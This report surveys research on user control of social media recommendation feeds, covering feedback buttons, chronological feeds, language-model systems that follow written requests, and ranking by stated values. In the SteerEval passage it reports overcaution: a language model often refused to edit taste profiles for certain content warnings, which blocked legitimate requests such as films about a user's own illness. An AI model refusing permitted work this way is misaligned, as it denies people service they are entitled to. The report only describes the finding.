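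People's sense of control also depends on features other than feedback buttons. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) and found that recommendations and autoplay mostly reduced people's sense of control, while search and playlists increased it. A person who searches for a video immediately sees a response to their request. YouTube could probably make people feel more in control by improving search, without changing what it recommends.

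Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, distinguish "perceptual agency", the ability to understand why a recommendation appears, from "behavioural agency", the ability to influence it. They showed 19 people a clickable mock-up of a TikTok-like app with several new controls, including settings for how much different kinds of data, such as searches or location, influenced recommendations, and a diary that linked users' actions to later changes in the feed. Participants said the features helped them understand how their actions affected recommendations and build trust in the system. Because the app was a simulation, their reactions can't show whether the controls would work in a real feed.

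The diary is promising because it could give people a comparison they can't make themselves. It might show that videos on a rejected subject fell from 30 a week to 12. To show the button's effect accurately, it would also have to estimate how many would have appeared if the person hadn't pressed the button, which a platform could do by looking at similar users who hadn't pressed it.

People can also underrate controls, so survey opinions are not a good substitute for measuring the feed. The 2,757 participants in Mozilla's survey felt that using the buttons didn't change their recommendations at all, but the experiment found that all four buttons had some effect. Participants in the survey by Liu and colleagues were more positive, perhaps because that survey asked for ratings only from people who had used a particular button, while Mozilla's volunteers had joined a project about recommendations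 that people regretted.

### Switching to a chronological feed

Switching to a chronological feed changes what people see much more than pressing "Not interested" does, and its effect is easier to verify. Two large experiments have studied what else changes when people switch.

In the first study, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports that these users spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on polarization or political attitudes.

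*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the second experiment, which took place on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. The researchers paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

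People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to reduce their use of X than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their feelings towards the two parties didn't change significantly.

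Turning the algorithm off did not produce the opposite effects. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had about the same political views as those who did not switch. They may have used X a little less, but the difference was not significant. This was the larger of the two groups, with about 3,800 people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain these results.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and some users responded by following conservative activists. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, users "continued to follow these accounts even after the algorithm was switched off". A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these users would still see some of what the algorithm had introduced.

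The evidence for this explanation is thinner than for the main result. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The experiment randomised which feed people used for seven weeks, but not which one they had used for years beforehand. People who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who had kept the default, and they might have reacted more strongly to the algorithm for some other reason, such as being less used to it.

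If the explanation is right, people who want to undo the algorithm's influence have to review the accounts they follow as well as change the feed. They would still have to review those accounts after TikTok's full reset, because it also keeps them.

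## Steering a feed with written requests

Users who leave the algorithmic feed lose its recommendations, and the buttons and topic lists inside it cover only the distinctions the platform has built in. Neither option helps someone who wants respectful posts from people they disagree with, because that request doesn't match a topic, keyword or account. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can roughly interpret such a request and identify posts that fit it. Researchers have used them to build recommenders that respond to written requests, and Meta now accepts such requests on Threads and Facebook.

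### From a sentence to a ranking score

CTRL-Rec, the system that Carroll and colleagues propose, adds the request to the usual ranking score as one more signal:

score(u,i,r) = score_base(u,i) + w_control × v(u,i,r)

Here r is the request, v is person u's predicted satisfaction with item i given that request, and w_control sets how much the request counts. The base score mostly reflects revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want, while v reflects their stated preference. The formula keeps the base score because nobody writes down all their tastes. Someone who asks for "something funny" probably likes some kinds of comedy more than others, and the system has to infer which from their history.

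Calculating v is the difficult part. The simplest method is to give a language model the request and one item, ask for a rating from 1 to 5, and repeat this for every item. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 give a score of 4.4. This is practical for a few hundred items, but a platform with a billion posts would have to run the model a billion times for each request.

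Carroll and colleagues therefore run the language model in advance on a large sample of requests and items, and train a much cheaper model to reproduce its ratings:

v(u,i,r) ≈ f(u,r)ᵀg(i)

The function f turns the person and the request into a list of numbers, and g turns the item into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the item's score. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for how historical an item is and one for how heated it is. A request for more history and less outrage might become (0.8, −0.5). A calm history lecture at (1, 0.1) would score 0.75, a furious argument about a war at (0.9, 0.8) would score 0.32, and a political rant at (0.1, 0.9) would score −0.37. Real lists are far longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings.

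The platform can calculate g(i) for every item before users write any requests. A new request then requires only one run of the model, to produce f(u,r), and a large but fast multiplication. For 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this method is at least 100 million times more efficient than querying a language model about every item.

A version for films uses MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. One language model generated requests of ten kinds, including passing moods, lasting rules and logical conditions such as 1990s horror without zombies. Another rated how well randomly chosen films matched the requests, which produced 220,000 training examples. The model trained on these examples therefore learns how a language model interprets a request, which could differ from what the person meant.

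### Why retrieval matters for written requests

A second advantage of calculating v by multiplying two lists is that platforms could search all their posts for ones that match a request. They already use this kind of calculation to search for posts that match a person's history.

Suppose someone asks for patient explanations of how central banks work. The platform has 40,000 such videos, but this person has never watched one, so only three are among the 1,700 candidates. A system that only re-ranks the candidates can move those three to the top but has no others to show, while one that applies the request to retrieval can bring in hundreds.

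Retrieval matters less when a user asks to see less of something. If 300 of the 1,700 candidates are political rants, re-ranking can push them down and still fill the screen from the other 1,400. Adding new candidates mainly helps people who want something their feed doesn't contain.

The best evidence for this argument is Meta's experiment on Instagram, where retrieving extra candidates had the largest effect. The two experiments on CTRL-Rec did not compare retrieval with re-ranking.

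### How far requests can move recommendations

Reachability is whether a person could get a particular set of recommendations by using the available controls. It sets an upper limit on steerability, which is how far people can actually move recommendations towards what they have in mind.

To measure reachability, Carroll and colleagues picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's top ten films resemble the other's. They first looked for the best combination of genre and decade filters. A language model then added written requests. It compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, checked the new list and tried again, up to three times from each starting set of filters.

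Filters alone closed much of the gap between users, especially those with very different tastes. Written requests then closed up to about 45% of the remaining gap for the more distant pairs and about 30% for the closest ones.

Distance here means the difference between the average characteristics of the two lists, so a list can come close to its target without containing the same films. The number of shared films generally rose too, but it fell in one group of distant pairs. The test also made steering easier than it is for real users, because the language model could see the target list, which real users don't have, and the researchers kept its best attempt.

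Carroll and colleagues tested written requests with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for logging and rating films. Each participant searched for films for eight minutes with only genre and decade filters, and for eight minutes with both the filters and written requests, in varying order. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests | Significant difference? |
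|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of controlling recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Value of the filters | 6.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

Participants found it much easier to express what they wanted with the text box, which is unsurprising because a menu of genres and decades lets them express very little. They also felt more in control, but this gain is smaller and harder to interpret. They could see which version had the text box, and people can feel more in control of a feed even when its settings do nothing. The drop in films they had already watched is better evidence that the requests improved the list. One participant said the filters mostly produced films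 he had heard of, or had watched and forgotten.

The study found no significant change in engagement, but with 19 people it could easily have missed a moderate loss. It counted pressing a button marked "Interested" as engagement. A social media company would care more about time spent, which the study couldn't measure because its sessions were fixed at eight minutes.

The value of w_control, 0.995, also limits what the study can show. Carroll and colleagues ranked all the films twice, once by base score, which reflects the person's history, and once by match with the request. They then mixed the two ranks, because this worked better than adding the raw scores. If w_control is the request's share of that mix, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the history ranking. History can still matter in a catalogue of tens of thousands of films. A film that ranks 10th for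 the request and 20,000th for history gets 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 20,000, or about 110. A film that ranks 100th on both gets 100 and comes first, because lower scores are better.

Even so, participants were using something close to a search engine personalized to their tastes. That suits people choosing a film, but a social media company would probably give requests much less weight. The participants were also film enthusiasts with an average age of 27, and most of the films were famous enough that language models had learned about them in training. The results may not apply to a feed of new videos uploaded by strangers.

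### Which requests work

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of requests on a different kind of recommender, in which a language model writes a short profile of a person's tastes and then rates films against it. The person steers the recommendations by editing the profile, for example by adding that they don't want to see films where the dog dies.

The tests covered 94 tags: 19 genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where people vote on whether films contain upsetting material. For each tag, the researchers took ten MovieLens users, asked for more or less of the tag, and compared the order of 100 films before and after. Fifty of the films had the tag, which gives 2,500 pairs of one film with the tag and one without. The researchers measured the change in the share of pairs in which the tagged film ranked higher. The table converts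 their results into numbers of pairs. If the films had started in random order, a perfect response would have changed 1,250 pairs.

| Type of tag | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | 274 | 164 |
| Content warnings | 80 | 42 |
| Genres, with the tag added to each film's description | 415 | 376 |
| Content warnings, with the tag added to each film's description | 303 | 430 |

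Most requests moved films in the right direction, including 89 of the 94 requests for more of something and 76 of the 94 requests for less. But many of the changes were too small for a person to notice. The request to avoid films where the dog dies changed about three pairs out of 2,500, so someone who relied on it would see almost as many of these films as before.

The lower rows show that much of this weakness came from missing information about the films rather than a failure to interpret the requests. The ranking model normally received only a film's title and a short description, which seldom reveal upsetting content. When the researchers also indicated which films had the tag, requests to avoid upsetting content worked about ten times as well.

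CTRL-Rec deals with this problem in advance by having a language model write a summary of each film that includes spoilers and content warnings. Zhou and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. A current model would know much more about films, but it would have less of an advantage with new social media posts, which no model can have learned about in training. The platform has to analyse the content of each new post before it can respond to a request.

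Zhou and colleagues also tested a faster ranker that turns the profile and each film into lists of numbers and compares them. It did better on requests for more of something, but requests for less of something moved the unwanted films up by about 118 pairs. Any mention of a dog's death seems to make a profile more similar to films about dogs dying, whether or not the person wants to see them.

CTRL-Rec also compares lists of numbers, but Carroll and colleagues trained it on requests that include exclusions, which should help it handle them. When they asked it for films with the feel of *Her* but not about AI, it returned *Garden State*, *Once* and *Lars and the Real Girl*. A few good examples are much weaker evidence than 940 trials, so any platform that uses this method should test requests for "less" separately.

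Stricter phrasing had a somewhat stronger effect. Rewriting the whole profile also worked better than adding a sentence at the end, perhaps because it removed older statements that contradicted the request. Zhou and colleagues started with 128 content warnings but dropped 53 because the language model often refused to edit the profile or badly misread the request, especially when asked for more of that content. Many of the dropped warnings concerned prejudice, graphic images or mental health. Somebody looking for films about an illness they have could therefore run into a safety rule meant for a different situation.

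The requests did little damage to the rest of a person's recommendations. The researchers checked how the system ranked the film each user had watched next against 49 other films that the request should have affected in the same way. On average, the film fell by at most 3.4 places. But it had started at only about 20th out of 50, and chance would put it at about 25th, so the profiles hadn't been very accurate to begin with.

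### Turning requests into rules people can check

Neither of these systems lets people easily check how it has interpreted a request. Pilot, the feed-building system for Bluesky, uses a language model to turn the request into proposed filters and weights, which take effect only if the person accepts them. The language model never scores or ranks the posts itself.

Goyal and colleagues asked ten people to compare three versions of Pilot. The simplest had buttons on each post for seeing more or fewer posts like it. The second added written requests, filters for words and accounts, and a visible list of the person's rules. The third added numerical weights, rules that match posts by meaning, explanations of why a post appeared, and a way to undo changes.

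The buttons let people express a judgement but not the reason for it. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system treated this as a dislike of art and design. Written requests can include the reason, but the second version often reduced them to keywords. A participant who asked for academic papers got a filter for the word "academic", which few papers contain. Another realised that a filter for "quantum physics" would miss physics papers for the same reason.

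Rules that matched posts by meaning worked better than rules that matched keywords. One participant excluded a dietary term by keyword and got an empty feed, but the posts came back after they switched the rule to match by meaning. The software that applies a rule therefore matters as much as the software that interprets the written request.

When people had all the controls, only four of the ten wrote a request, while nine used the buttons on posts. Most had already built the feed they wanted in other ways. They liked clicking on labels inside a post to show which part of it they meant. For example, after seeing a post about podcasts and Elon Musk, a person could ask for more of the first and less of the second. Some people used written requests first, to avoid thinking of keywords, and others used them only when keywords failed.

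Four participants found one of the simpler versions more demanding than a fuller one, largely because they had to keep correcting the simpler version. Eight people trusted the simplest version's interpretation of their wishes and nine trusted the fullest, but only six trusted the middle one, which listed their rules without showing what the rules did. However, only one person said the simplest version got in the way of reading, compared with three for the middle one and five for the fullest.

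Rules also accumulate, and people have to clean up old instructions that no longer give them what they want. Goyal and colleagues call this work "preference debt". One participant expected to spoil the feed with quick reactions and then go back every few days to repair it. A written request that never expires would add to this debt.

Six participants wanted more variety, more balance or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts, which none of the versions could provide. One wanted the algorithm to ignore their instructions about 10% of the time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that CTRL-Rec has the same limitation, because it scores each item separately. If someone asks for half their feed to be history, adding points to history posts might fill a tenth of the feed with them or all of it, depending on the other candidate posts. To meet the request, the system would have to count the history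 posts as it builds the feed, or reserve places for them.

Goyal and colleagues' study is small, and nearly all the participants worked or studied in science or technology. Everyone used the simplest version first, which makes it harder to compare that version fairly with the others. The researchers looked at what people could express and correct, but didn't measure whether the participants' feeds improved.

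### People who don't know what to ask for

Written requests only work if people can say what they want. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) use the term "vague intent" for wanting a different feed without being able to say how it should differ. Both work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. In interviews with 12 daily users of such apps, all said their feeds became repetitive, and nine said they wanted something different but couldn't describe it. Four had tried searching, including one who would open the search bar and stare at it.

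Xie and Qi's RED-REC system starts the exchange with the user. After a person scrolls past about 20 posts, it shows a button that opens a description of their feed, such as 75% food and fashion with an occasional pause on travel. The system offers three or four options, including more travel, less food or a surprise, and asks at most one follow-up question. It then replaces 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh, so the feed changes gradually.

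In a laboratory study with 28 people, half used RED-REC and half used a chat panel that asked how it could help and waited for a reply. Both tools used the same language model. The researchers had filled about 80% of each starting feed with two or three topics, and gave participants 15 minutes to change it if they wanted to.

| Measure | Chat panel that waited | RED-REC |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of post viewed | 4.1 | 7.4 |
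| Average time to find a post from a rare category | 247 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Average characters typed | 73 | 6 |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Sense of control, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.1 (not significant) |

Seven of the 14 people with the chat panel didn't open it in the first five minutes. Four of them later said they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. A platform that adds an empty text box to its feed can expect many people to ignore it for one of these reasons.

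The comparison doesn't show which part of RED-REC made the difference, because it tested the feed descriptions, suggested options and new subjects together. Some of the extra variety follows from the design, since the system replaces a quarter of a narrow feed with other subjects. RED-REC users spent about twice as long on each new post as on each original one, which is better evidence that they liked the change. But a 15-minute laboratory session can't show whether they would still want those posts a week later.

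Suggested options also give the platform more influence over what people ask for. If it never offers "fewer videos overall", few people will think to ask for it. RED-REC reduces this risk by keeping a text box beside the options, and some people used it once they had a better idea of what they wanted. Of the nine who went on to a third round, four typed their own request.

### Written requests on Threads and Facebook

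Meta's first written control for Threads required people to make their requests in public. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a person types "Dear Algo" in a public post and says what they want to see more or less of, and Threads then adjusts their feed for three days. Meta launched the feature in February 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. PhoneArena notes that people can delete a request before it expires.

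Other users can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. This could help people who only vaguely know what they want, who may find it easier to recognise a good request than to write one. But a public post is a poor way to ask for fewer posts about miscarriage or debt, because it reveals that the subject is painful. In June 2026, Threads added Your Algo, which lets people make requests privately and choose whether they last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News.

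Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, on how the requests work. Threads has to approve a request before it takes effect, ideally within minutes. Posts that appear because of a request carry a note explaining why, so people can see at least some of its effect. Hayes also says that if people engage with many of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them.

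That last feature probably works better for requests for "more" than for requests for "less". Someone who asks for baseball and clicks on it for three days gives the main system new evidence of that interest. Someone who asks for less stressful news has fewer stressful posts to skip, so those posts could return on the fourth day.

In October 2026 Meta brought written requests to Facebook's main feed and to Reels. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can add or remove interests by typing into a chatbot prompt. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words, according to InternetUA's *Facebook дозволить власними словами налаштувати стрічку й Reels* (2026). This addresses the problem that Pilot's users had with buttons, which recorded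 their judgement but not the reason for it.

Meta says that Facebook combines the written request with existing information about the person's preferences, and that recommendations change within the same session. CTRL-Rec takes the same general approach. Meta's announcement gives no formula for weighting requests, according to *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), Postoria's guide for marketers.

Auditors could estimate the effect of written requests without knowing the formula by adding them to the kind of test Kaplan and colleagues ran on TikTok. They should test requests for more of something separately from requests for less, and include some about tone or upsetting content. A system that responds well to "more baseball" may still do almost nothing for somebody who wants to avoid posts about dying pets.

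## Ranking by what people say they value

A written request adjusts a ranking score that still depends mostly on behaviour. Some researchers would change the score itself so that, even without a request, a feed favours posts people say they value.

Recommenders came to rely mainly on behaviour partly because companies could collect so much data on it. Netflix's early recommender used star ratings, but Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to signals such as clicks and purchases. But people also click on things they wouldn't choose to see. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has warned that careless ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from", according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today.

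### Two selves and one feed

A platform that wants only to make its users happy can still misread their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

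Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling.

Suppose the reflective self gets an average value v from each item it wants, and could gain W by spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, it wants another with probability q. It therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. It is then ready to leave, but each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) items. The reflective self gets nothing from these extra items and loses W on each. For a whole visit, the averages are:

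items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the reflective self wants five items and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform picks more compulsive content.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
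| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −9) |

A platform that tested these versions by counting items viewed would choose p = 0.9, which nearly triples viewing but removes 90% of the value. If it then raised p slightly more, the user would stop visiting. The model can therefore explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

The platform can't detect the problem from viewing figures alone. If p had been 0 and the platform had made its content interesting enough for the reflective self to want 14 items, the user would also have viewed 14, but the visit would have been worth 28 instead of 1.

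Compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for the user. If v = 3 + p, a visit is worth the most to the user, 11.5, when p is about 0.55. Viewing peaks when p is about 0.94, but a visit is then worth nothing. Engagement can also be a poor measure of value when nobody is acting on impulse. For example, people may keep watching a long series of instructional videos only because it takes so long to reach the point.

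Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform use surveys to find out which kind of content it has. The platform could check whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions, or ask how much they had meant to watch. In the example, users would answer "five items" whatever the value of p, and the difference between that and 14 would reveal the problem. But the platform shouldn't aim to minimise regret alone, since it could do that by having nobody open the app.

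The model shows how time spent and value can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones.

### What people think of the posts an algorithm picks

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests for this divergence on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

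The table shows the differences between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
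| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the study doesn't support the view that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want. But the political tweets the algorithm picked were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and people wanted them less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it would have looked successful by that measure.

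Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 tweets they had judged. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed was less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. Some of this improvement was almost inevitable, because people reported their feelings and their preferences in the same survey, and a feed without the tweets they rejected would contain fewer that had annoyed them. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning that the researchers hadn't registered it in advance.

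As a side effect, the third feed showed readers fewer tweets from the other political side, which almost entirely explains why it was less partisan. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' views of the other side were not significantly better than with the engagement feed. Letting people choose their own posts may therefore reduce the attacks they see on their own side without reducing those they see on their opponents.

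This result is a problem for the two-selves model if the model is taken to mean that the reflective self is fairer than the impulsive one. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

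A small change to how the ranking broke ties avoided much of the problem. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers had ordered tied tweets at random. When they put the less hostile ones first instead, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. A platform could do this without overriding anyone's answers. It would be similar to, but milder than, the down-ranking that Piccardi and colleagues tested on X.

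The side effect may also depend on which posts are available. About half of the 20 tweets came from the engagement feed, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that when participants arranged their own news feeds, their exposure to opposing views stayed at a similar level. Those feeds also differed more from an engagement-maximising order than a random order did. However, 30% of the people interviewed were political independents, who may have less reason to avoid one side.

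A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. It covered 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and used 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The accounts people followed tended to express values they shared (an average correlation of 0.30). But the values that the algorithm promoted from those accounts' posts tended to conflict with the user's own (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

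Replies may be part of the reason. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did. X weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes, so when people reply to tell a stranger they are wrong, the system may become much more likely to show them other posts they disagree with.

Epstein and colleagues present this as a theory that still needs a causal test, and they have little data on replies. They recorded 961 actions by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. X has since published a much lower weight for replies, so the mismatch may have shrunk. Still, the result suggests that a platform could bring its feed closer to people's values by relying on different behaviour, without asking them anything.

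### Letting people choose the values

People could say once what they value and let software judge the posts, since asking them about every post isn't practical. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built such a system with Schwartz's 19 values. The language model GPT-4o scores how strongly a post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system multiplies each score by that value's weight and adds the results.

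Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about neighbours raising money for a sick child might score 6 for caring and 0 for the other values, which gives it 6 points. A post about a colleague's promotion might score 1 for caring, 5 for achievement and 2 for power, which gives it 1 + 2.5 − 2 = 1.5 points.

The scale gives a post 0 for caring whether it contradicts that value or has nothing to do with it. Turning up "caring" therefore raises kind posts but can't move a cruel post below a weather forecast. The sum also favours posts that express many values strongly, so people who want a less moralising feed might not get one.

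In the first of two experiments, 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed, one in the platform's order and one ranked by a value they held. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The rate was 90% when the value was caring, but 47%, no better than chance, when it was avoiding upset to others.

In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognised it 61.5% of the time. Someone who truly recognised the feed in 23% of trials and guessed in the rest would also score 61.5%. If people can't tell that their settings have had an effect, they can't correct them, so a few sliders may be more useful than 19.

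People may also recognise a feed without preferring it, and the single-session experiments didn't test whether they would choose the value-ranked feed for everyday use. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the new order and X's, and concluded that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. That conclusion is too strong, because X's algorithm had already picked all the posts they reordered. A random shuffle of those posts would also have a near-zero correlation with X's order.

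In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered people many more values to choose from. They collected 145 values from six existing lists, dropped those that software can't judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged the ones that overlapped. The remaining 78 include wisdom, humour and spam, which people can choose to see less of. A browser extension gathers about 70 posts from the user's X feed, uses a language model to rate each one from 0 to 2 on the chosen values, and reorders them within about ten seconds.

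Ten of the 12 people who tried both a single list and the full menu preferred the full menu. In a larger experiment with 257 people, those who could adjust all 78 values often turned up knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and turned down spam. Nearly a third of this group adjusted even the least popular value. A platform that offered only a handful of values would leave out some that many people want to adjust.

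The weights people chose also depended on which values they were offered. People offered a short list that included "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those offered the full list gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think the second group found more precise ways to express the same wish, such as "tolerance" or "broadminded". That is plausible, but it means a platform can't treat a slider setting as a measure of how much someone cares about equality.

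Both systems could let people shut out values they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a person can raise or lower the share of any value compared with what other users see. That would reduce the risk, but it would also override the choices of the people who feel most strongly.

### How companies use surveys and button presses

Platforms already use some stated preferences in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public and leaked documents and a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were using surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?"

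A platform can put such questions to only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts, so it trains a model on their answers to predict the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in answers. Milli and colleagues built their feed from people's real answers about each tweet, so a platform that relied on predictions would probably get a weaker result.

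The wording of a survey also affects the answers. People may respond quite differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, most answers are 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" with three kinds of good in between. A company can influence the result through its choice of question, and can look for a harmless-sounding one that justifies a demotion it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have said that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

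Clicks on controls such as "see less" are also sparse. Any user can press the buttons at any time, but on most platforms only a few percent use any control apart from following accounts. At Facebook, people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Button presses also come mostly from a small group of active users, whereas surveys reach a random sample.

These few presses are still useful when a platform learns from all of them together. In 2022 Facebook added clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to a model that predicts dislike. Its survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But when one person's clicks affect what other people see, groups can abuse them. Some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help their own cause. Platforms have responded to such abuse by capping the effect of these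 signals or giving each user a trust score.

Companies care most about the effect on retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. The evidence is better for quality scores, which rate a post as clickbait, for example, without asking the person viewing it. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing fell by 0.5% in three weeks, recovered within three months and then rose above that of a comparison group.

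Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature based on experiments that last only one or two weeks. A change that made people happier and more loyal could easily fail such a test. But the same evidence doesn't support ranking without using people's behaviour. In the 2020 experiments on chronological feeds, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

### Which preference should count

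The case for following stated preferences rests on four claims: people often click on posts they don't want, what they say is closer to what they want, they know enough to say it, and the feed hasn't already shaped their answers. If all four are true, a platform should follow people's answers whenever those answers conflict with their clicks.

The evidence for the claim about clicks is good, at least for political posts. But clicking on posts they don't want to see doesn't prove that people are acting compulsively. Someone might reply to a false claim about vaccines because they think somebody should, while wishing they had never seen it. Kleinberg and colleagues model compulsion but don't measure it, and neither do the two studies of Twitter and X. Evidence that people repeatedly break time limits they set for themselves would be better.

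People's stated preferences may be aspirational. A person might ask for documentaries because they would like to be someone who watches documentaries, but then skip them. Instagram users were slightly more likely to like videos they had asked for than other videos, but they spent less time on the requested ones. This could mean that the requests were partly aspirational, or that people valued the videos without feeling compelled to keep watching.

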